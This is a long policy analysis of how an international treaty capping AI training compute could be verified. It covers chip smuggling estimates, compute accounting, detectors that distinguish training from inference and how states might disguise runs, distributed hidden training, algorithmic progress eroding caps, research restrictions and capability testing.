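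Every hidden site also needs workers, who could report it. Parshall expects a technician to visit each group of 16 chips about once a year, and electricians or building staff may wonder what the machines are for. Wasil and colleagues propose paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. This works only if employees can reach the inspectors, which a determined government could prevent.

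### The chips that are already missing

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the results show how well governments currently track chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a central estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had got through by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

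The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or missing. To estimate the total, Epoch AI guessed that authorities and reporters had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and their typical sales, was about the same. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025).

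Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it found about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of them reached China. A treaty inspector would still have to report the shortfall, because 50,000 chips could in two months complete a training run forbidden under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

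The Chinese government may already know about many of the smuggled chips. Reselling them is legal in China, and many probably sit in ordinary data centres. If China joined a treaty, it could declare them, but American officials would not know what number to expect. Declarations of 300,000 and 1.5 million smuggled chips would both fall within Epoch AI's range, and the difference is more than enough for any forbidden run in the table above.

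American sales records are even less useful for counting the chips China makes for itself. Huawei now supplies more of China's AI compute than Nvidia does, measured by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. For now, outsiders can roughly check Huawei's output against its limited supply of high-bandwidth memory. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more of the memory, which will then be a less useful guide to how many chips Huawei can build.

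Outsiders can also study individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a public directory updated on 6 November 2026, covers a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, and expects it to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The estimate is based on satellite images of the site and its cooling equipment, Huawei's statements, and what analysts know about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips.

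Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site uses, but estimating the number of chips from that power requires an assumption about which chips are inside. Epoch AI thinks they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. If they were H100s, which need about 1.3 kilowatts each including their share of the server, the same 170 megawatts could run about 130,000 of them. That differs from Epoch AI's estimate by roughly 50,000 chips, ten times the hidden stock that could break MIRI's cap in six days. An inspector with permission to open the racks could find out which chips are inside in an afternoon. But even if Epoch AI's estimate is exact and Huawei declares every chip, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

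## Checking what the chips were used for

Counting the chips at a site does not show whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The usual proposal for finding out is called compute accounting. The operator declares every job that its chips ran, and inspectors re-run a random sample of the jobs to check the declarations. The inspectors then compare the chip-hours that all the declared jobs needed with the chip-hours that the chips were running, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run, the site cannot have carried one out.

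*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four claims. Inspectors have to establish that the declared jobs ran as described, that the rules allowed them, that the known data centres ran nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Chip inventories address the last claim. A rational cheater will target the claim that inspectors check least well, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

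### Balancing the hours

At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. If its operator can account for more than 92% of them, too few remain for a secret training run of that size. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 99.9%.

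Unexplained hours also add up across sites. A country with fifty such data centres could reach 10^26 FLOP by diverting about 0.16% of the hours at each, so the tolerance has to apply to the national total.

Electricity meters on the servers can show how many hours the chips were running. The hard part is working out how many hours a declared job needed:

chip-hours explained = operations in the job ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × share of the peak achieved)

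According to Baker and colleagues, the share of peak speed that a job reaches can be anything from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well the engineers have written the program. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and declares one training job of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who assume the job ran at 40% of peak speed will conclude that it used 6.9 million hours, nearly all of them. But if the engineers reached 50%, the job took only 5.6 million hours. That leaves 1.6 million hours, enough for a secret run of about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

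Inspectors could assume that every company runs its chips at 50% of their peak speed. An honest company that only managed 40% would then be unable to account for a fifth of its chip hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such companies technical help to reach the assumed speed, though they admit this would transfer technology. A parliament might be reluctant to approve inspections that make a rival's data centres faster.

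Another option is to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an operation, because chips often repeat a calculation during training instead of fetching the earlier result from memory. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in this kind of accounting create loopholes. They propose seven principles for designing accounting standards, partly to avoid discouraging safety work that would add to a developer's total.

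### Re-running a sample

The chip hours add up only if the declared jobs are real. During a training run, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An inspector can pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, re-run the training from the earlier one with the declared data and program, and see whether it produces the later one. If 5% of the segments between checkpoints are falsely recorded, re-running 90 randomly chosen segments gives a 99% chance of including at least one false one. For inference, the inspector re-runs a sample of users' questions and compares the answers with those on record. Both sides would want this done at a secure site, because the records contain the developer's most valuable secrets.

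Rerunning a computation does not always reproduce the recorded result exactly, even when the record is accurate. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove this variation from inference with fairly little overhead, for example by using whole numbers and recording every random choice. For training, inspectors might have to learn how much variation is normal. In some early experiments, this variation was small compared with the differences caused by cheating.

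A forged record might be wrong in only a few places, which a random sample would probably miss. Inspectors could require random starting weights and a random order for the training data, so that an operator cannot choose either to suit a forgery. They could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised some of its most recent training data, as a real one should have. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. A random order is also impossible in the later stage of training if the model's own attempts at a task become the next training data.

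Declarations are easier to check if the operator is committed to its data before it learns which parts inspectors will examine. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes placing simple devices called network taps on the cables inside a data centre to record the traffic between machines. The inspectors at first receive only cryptographic fingerprints of this traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for them to examine. If it has altered the data, the fingerprints will no longer match. This works best against a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, since failing to produce matching data even once would expose it.

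### Six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent "layers" of verification. Each layer could in principle check all four claims on its own.

The first layer uses security features built into the chips. These can stop a chip from starting unless it has approved system software, which then logs the chip's work and signs the log with a secret key. This would give inspectors a more detailed record than any other layer. But they would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed or made, and current security features can probably be broken. If the existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

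Two more layers use separate devices that technicians can add to existing chips and that both sides can take apart and examine. The first uses network taps, which could capture everything that passes between individual chips only if manufacturers redesigned some of the hardware around the chips. The taps are useless if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key. The second combines re-running with sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. It cannot detect violations smaller than its margin of error, and a small margin might require a sensor for every chip.

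The remaining three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project of that size would involve many people who might reveal it. To protect them, the treaty could require relevant employees to visit an office that the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something. A government could still choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team can be smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

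If three layers of verification each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, a violation would go undetected one time in eight. Real layers will be less independent when one government can pressure the chip designer, the data centre and the staff. But the layers also strengthen each other, because the engineers who tamper with a chip or a sensor are potential whistleblowers.

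Only the three layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a more optimistic assessment of a few narrower measures, including recomputing a model's outputs. It estimates that governments might need about a year to put these measures in place, and that developers would need at least a year to find new training methods that worked around them, unless AI greatly accelerated the research.

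All six layers are meant to detect large violations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips working for several months. A smaller run, using 2,000 H100s for two months, would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the cap in MIRI's draft. A state could therefore exceed that cap with a run too small for most of these layers to detect reliably.

### Recognising training from outside

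Inspectors would have fewer jobs to re-run if they could tell from physical measurements which machines were training. Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text, because it takes about six operations per weight for each token, while inference takes about two. The operator can slow training down or mix it with other work, but cannot change the weights without the extra calculation.

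In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce to detect training. They recorded nine quantities every second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre type. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and the rest were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. A program that had learned from examples classified half-minute stretches of new runs as training or not, and was correct 98.2% of the time.

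Almost half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the detector to recognise them. The detector caught every disguise it had already seen. To imitate a cheat with a new idea, they also tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of its training examples. It caught 15 of the families at least 90% of the time, but caught the hardest, which they designed by studying the inner workings of an earlier version of the detector, only 42.6% of the time.

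The detector did better when several chips were training together, catching at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip runs. This is encouraging for inspectors, since any forbidden run would need many chips. However, no experiment used more than eight chips, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

An operator who controls the machine can also falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. Without such hardware, their accuracy figures mean little against a hostile state. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid the problem by measuring from outside the machine. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 genuine recordings covered 17 AI models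 and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings of training under four disguises. When they tested the detector on a disguise it had not seen, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the brief trace a chip leaves when it updates the weights raised that rate to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule after studying the fourth disguise, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one.

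The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the previous section, 5,000 hidden H100s needed 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. With this slowdown they would need about 80 to 190 days, which gives inspectors more time to find them by other means. The slowdown might be different in a real data centre, because Gargiulo and Kulp measured it on one chip and fairly small models.

An external probe needs a guard or a tamper-proof enclosure, and somebody has to let inspectors in to install it. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs no new sensors, but it relies on trustworthy readings. The two methods could be used together. In a separate test on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that some disguises made the main processor work much harder. The extra power use showed up at the wall socket but not in the AI chip's own readings.

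### Ten machines in ten thousand

If secret training is rare, most of the detector's alarms will be false despite its high accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari report that it flagged 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Suppose inspectors apply it once to 10,000 machines that are supposed to be doing inference, and ten are secretly being used for training. The inspectors will probably catch all ten, but they will also flag about 306 of the 9,990 machines doing only inference, so only about one flag in 32 will be correct.

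The proportion depends on how many machines are used to cheat, which depends on the cap. The figures in the table are for machines with eight H100s each.

| Machines secretly training, out of 10,000 | Largest run they could finish in a year | Guilty machines flagged | Honest machines flagged | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^24 FLOP | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 10^25 FLOP | 99 | 303 | 25% |
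| 1,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 989 | 275 | 78% |

Violating a high cap involves so many machines that false alarms hardly hinder detection, but under MIRI's lower cap, most of the same detector's alarms are false.

Inspectors could wait for several flags in a row. Requiring three would clear almost every honest machine if the half-minute readings were independent, but an honest job that resembles training in one reading will probably still resemble it in the next two. Inspectors could also make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more cheats. The false alarm rate might also be quite different in a real data centre, whose machines do many kinds of work that the experiment left out.

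A flag can therefore only start an inquiry. The inspectors can ask the operator what each of the 316 machines was doing and re-run part of the declared job. That much work is manageable, but making 316 accusations would probably end the treaty. If the answers are unsatisfactory, Baker and colleagues suggest progressively tougher steps, from a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the machines.

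The parties would need to agree on these steps in advance. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit of memory. If the operator can always blame a fault, it has little reason to fear detection.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might also divide one training run among several places, so that each part looks too small to matter. This is easier for inspectors to detect when a customer rents the chips from several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect jobs that customers have split up to avoid regulation. Rahman and Tajdari add that this depends on each company being able to recognise training on its own machines.

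Compute accounting does not help with undeclared chips, because inspectors cannot measure their use. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training runs on hidden sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents each, joined by ordinary internet connections, and found that a well-funded developer could exceed all the main thresholds that governments and researchers have proposed. The hardware would cost less than $2 million at 10^24 FLOP but nearly $4 billion at 10^26, because the sites work together less efficiently as their number grows. At 10^25 FLOP, the hidden network would cost about three times as much as a single data centre. Scher and Thiergart had used a 30% higher cost as an example for larger sites.

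The hidden developer would also get a worse model, because the limited memory at each site rules out a large one. A distributed run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would break the treaty, but in Rahman's simulation it produces a model only about as good as an ordinary data centre could train with a fifth of that compute. Rahman extrapolated from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, mostly with pessimistic assumptions, so a real network might do better.

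MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how this research led to the memory limit in its draft treaty. Under the limit, a cheater needs five times as many sites and nearly twice as much money. MIRI expects chip tracking, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to expose any network large enough to train a frontier model. Finding one site may not be enough, because its owner could say that the 16 chips there were not connected to anything else, and inspectors would have to prove otherwise from whatever internet traffic they could trace.

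### Limiting research instead of training runs

All of these checks aim to prevent large training runs. But developers also use a lot of compute on experiments that lead to better training methods, and many of these experiments are individually too small for a cap to cover. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable.

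Each company would keep a log of its chip-hours, recording what each job was, who ran it and on which model. It would sort the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check these totals. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a company with no limit spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. With a limit, this falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

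Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that more robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. Nobody has yet tried to reproduce that figure in a full audit of a rival state's companies.

An error of 6% may be small enough for slowing research. If a company reports using 20% of its compute for capabilities research and actually uses 26%, it is still doing far less of that research than it would at 66%. But the error is much too large for enforcing a cap on single training runs. If it is 6% of all compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide the use of 60,000 of them, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

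A tighter limit would also make the error more serious. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers requiring companies to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for capabilities research, so an error of 6% of total compute would exceed the whole allowance.

The auditor also has to decide what each job was for. Suppose researchers train a model to notice mistakes in its own reasoning. This might make the model safer, and would probably also make it better at mathematics. Dean and Larsen would count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. But they allow other research to have "minimal" effects on capabilities, and somebody has to decide what is minimal. They admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact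 boundary matters little as long as companies cannot make large gains from permitted work, but somebody would also have to judge which gains are large.

The Institute for Progress has a similar plan, which would shift compute away from automated AI research only once that research passed a threshold of serious risk. Someone would first have to specify which activities are risky and where the threshold lies.

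AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid some of these decisions. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything. However, researchers might keep their employer's best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter most.

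## Adjusting a compute cap as training methods improve

OpenAI used about the same number of FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). An inspector who measured both training runs perfectly would record nearly the same compute for each, even though the second run produced a more capable model.

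How long a compute cap stays useful depends largely on the pace of algorithmic progress, which includes better network designs, training methods and data.

### Older and newer estimates

In a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. This is the standard estimate, and Scher and Thiergart used it in their work on verification. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text.

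Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of performance, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. Depending on how one combines the lines, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year. MIRI's guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median factor of about 10 from direct comparisons of models, with individual results from 2 to 400, and calls this method quite unreliable. Epoch AI also estimates 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

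The ranges are wide partly because many of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Some developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of only 1.6 a year, but it holds the training data and model size fixed. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for much of the saving, so this estimate leaves out part of what a treaty would have to deal with.

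### Catching up with a paused leader

Suppose a treaty stops the leading developer, while a hidden project with less compute keeps improving its methods. The project catches up once its savings make up for the compute it lacks:

years to catch up = log(leader's compute ÷ project's compute) ÷ log(factor saved each year)

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, does this calculation at the older rate. A project with 10% of the leader's compute needs a little over two years, and one with 1% needs about four and a half. The newer rates leave much less time:

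| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Source of the rate | Time to catch up with 10% of the leader's compute | Time to catch up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 2.8 | Ho and colleagues (halving every eight months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 | MIRI, guess for 2026 | 9 months | 18 months |
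| 60 | MIRI, highest estimate | 7 months | 13 months |

Matching the leader is dangerous only if the leader was close to something dangerous when it stopped. MIRI set the cap in its draft treaty below the level it considers dangerous, partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, a cap of 10^24 would leave a hundredfold margin. The last column shows how long that margin would last.

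### Would progress slow down under a cap?

These rates come from years when AI companies kept getting more chips and researchers. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause reduces both.

A cap on the size of training runs would also hold back some algorithmic progress if many improvements save compute only in ever larger runs, and there is some experimental support for this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained language models with and without important innovations of 2012 to 2023. For small training runs, they could account for less than a hundredfold saving in compute over the whole period, compared with the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Much of the difference came from a few changes that save more compute the larger the run is, the most important being the Transformer,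 the network design behind most of today's language models.

Negotiators should not count on it. The largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, and the results for bigger runs are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also points out that a long compute shortage might lead developers to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

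AI systems could speed up AI progress by doing the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this happens only if AI systems take over more kinds of research task and also do each task with less compute, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws. The data are too poor to treat this figure as a probability. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training runs and experiments, which a treaty would restrict. Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of this compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, but does not rule one out.

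### What a limit on training leaves out

Post-training is any training that follows pre-training. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A well-drafted cap counts post-training compute too, but post-training can improve a model out of proportion to the compute it uses. A single post-training innovation has usually improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A model trained just under a cap of 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like an older one trained with 10^25.

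MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of some of them. At the chip speed used earlier, 16 H100s would need about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP. The draft lets people keep that many chips unmonitored, so an owner willing to wait could exceed the cap without hiding extra hardware.

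Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each question. This does not change the weights, so it adds nothing to the training compute total. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that if dangerous performance requires a great deal of inference compute, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. It would be much worse if a few chips were enough, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful.

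Another way around the cap is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using about 3% of the training compute. The usual compute count covers only the smaller model's training run, even though the result depends on both runs. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up, but it does not by itself let them surpass the best existing model. It therefore matters most if developers have already trained models that the treaty is meant to prevent.

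Finally, someone might invent a method that needs far less compute. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the older rate. People learn from much less data than current models do, so another such invention is probably possible, and inspectors might get little warning of it.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

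The simplest fix is to lower the cap every year. If it starts at 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the cap has to be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. The number of hidden H100s that could exceed it within a year drops from about 8,000 to 33. After a little over five and a half years, the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would be enough. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, they would be enough after two years and eight months. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

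Negotiators would also have to choose how fast the cap falls. Dividing it by 3 each year lowers it by a factor of 9 after two years, while dividing it by 10 each year lowers it by a factor of 100. If the treaty uses the threefold rate but training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the cap after two years is about 11 times too high and may allow dangerous models. If the rates are reversed, the cap is about 11 times too low and forbids harmless models.

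Better measurements would help, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that accurate ones could require companies to train extra models they would never use. Inspectors under MIRI's draft would get some evidence without extra training runs, because they monitor permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and can test the resulting models. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores as well as an older one trained with 10^24, the cap is probably too high. But these tests would not reveal anything about methods that a state keeps secret.

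Somebody also has to approve any change that is not in the schedule. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China must both agree to keep the lower cap, so either can end it.

Lowering the cap does nothing about models that developers have already trained. Developers could delete those models, but other states could not confirm that no copies remained. Developers save many copies during ordinary training, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the schedule for lowering the cap turns out to be too slow, a later reduction may not undo the damage from models trained in the meantime.

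### Extending the limit to inference

A treaty could cover everything the chips do, including inference, but inspections would have to become much more intrusive. Inspectors would have to distinguish one kind of inference from another, whereas the detectors in the previous section only had to distinguish training from inference. That would be hard because a model explaining neural networks to a student performs much the same kind of computation as a model designing a better training method.

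Barnett suggests either looking for forbidden tasks or confirming that the chips run only approved models. Checking for approved models seems easier, since inspectors can re-run a sample of the work without judging what the user wanted. This check is enough only if the approved models are safe whatever people ask of them. Otherwise, inspectors have to look at what users are doing and find even small groups of chips.

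MIRI concedes in its draft that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, MIRI thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, but that is harder to assume now. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, and interprets this as a sign that AI is helping them.

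If inspectors cannot rule out forbidden uses, the draft requires the owners to switch the chips off. A shutdown is easy to verify, but it would end the everyday AI services that make a treaty easier for the public to accept.

### Restricting research

The third way to keep a compute cap effective is to slow algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. It would also ban research into more efficient AI chips and into training methods that work outside monitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before the run began. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

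A state with a secret programme would be unlikely to use its discoveries in a declared run. The draft relies mainly on people to find such a programme. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones, track where they were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would provide further information. MIRI thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

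The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, so someone in a secret state programme might have to confess in front of the state that runs it. Honest researchers would also come under suspicion. For illustration, if 50 out of 10,000 researchers worked in secret, and interviewers correctly suspected half of them and wrongly suspected 2% of everyone else, they would suspect 25 guilty people and 199 innocent ones. One confession could expose the whole programme, but the interviewers would have to get it from someone who worked in it.

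Research restrictions also do poorly on the earlier checklist. Ideas leave few physical traces, and there is no unit for how far a study advances AI. Whether a project is forbidden can depend on how its results could be used, which was also the difficulty with biological laboratories. If much of the progress comes from better data, the restrictions would also have to cover companies that prepare training data, which would mean monitoring many more people. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective if AI systems take over the research.

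Researchers still need chips for their experiments, and Carlsmith thinks this helps quite a bit with verification. But being highly confident that no secret project exists anywhere would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than monitoring chips. A compute cap meant to last for decades therefore depends on a rule about research that inspectors cannot check nearly as well as they can count chips. The argument that compute is easy to verify fully applies only to a cap that does not have to last long.

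### How long a cap could hold

Carlsmith accepts that these difficulties could make a pause lasting decades fail, but still defends compute limits. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. The coalition could plan for algorithmic progress and tighten its limits over time. Carlsmith also expects these first years to be the most valuable for alignment research, since researchers could start with the easiest improvements.

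Carlsmith's "few years" look safer at the older rate than at the newer ones. Finding more of the hidden chips would help, since by the formula above, every tenfold cut in a hidden project's compute delays it by 2.2 years at the older rate, one year at a tenfold yearly rate and about seven months at a sixtyfold rate. Slowing research from tenfold to threefold progress a year would also help, because a project of any size would then need about twice as long to catch up.

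Research restrictions could therefore be worth having even if nobody could verify them fully. MIRI suggests that governments start by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A hidden project can now use whatever other laboratories publish. If those laboratories stopped publishing, the project would have to make more discoveries itself. That would probably slow it down, though inspectors would have no good way to tell by how much.

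## Testing what a model can do

A capability limit would still apply if developers found ways to train with less compute. A treaty that forbids models that can do a certain thing covers any such model, whether the developer used 10^26 FLOP or 10^24 to train it. A capability limit is also closer than a compute limit to what governments fear, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without help.

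Inspection would take four steps. The parties first agree on a set of tests and a maximum score for any model. Inspectors then confirm that the model they are testing is the one the developer actually uses, try to get the best performance out of it, and compare its score with the agreed maximum. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic tools for confirming a model's identity fairly soon. They were less hopeful about the tests themselves, because the science of testing models was still young.

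Inspectors learn more from a high score than from a low one. If a model breaks into a test network, they know it can break into that kind of network, but if it fails, it might still succeed with different instructions, better tools or more time. One success can therefore prove a violation, while even a long series of failures only makes compliance more likely. This makes it hard for honest parties to a treaty to prove that they have complied.

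### How far effort moves a score

The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work longer. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may read and write on each task, and a model that reaches the cap fails the task. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, raised these caps for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

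On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token cap from one million to ten million added 11.7 percentage points to the average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9 points. The gain was 15.5 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test whose usual cap is already high, nearly doubling the cap added only 0.3 points. These are averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems. Newer models generally did more with a high cap, so a fixed cap may hide more ability as models improve.

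AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls to 80%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increases this length for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. If a treaty banned models that could manage eight-hour tasks, whether these models were legal would depend on which cap the testers used.

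AISI therefore treats any score that was still rising when the test stopped as a lower bound. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same gain, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. Governments could afford quite a few doublings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces the company's September 2026 model, gives list prices at which 50 million tokens cost at most $2,500. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would then cost at most $1.25 million. Even at a billion tokens per attempt, which one recent model used to rebuild an existing program, the same test would cost at most $25 million. It is harder to know whether the score would have kept rising with a larger budget.

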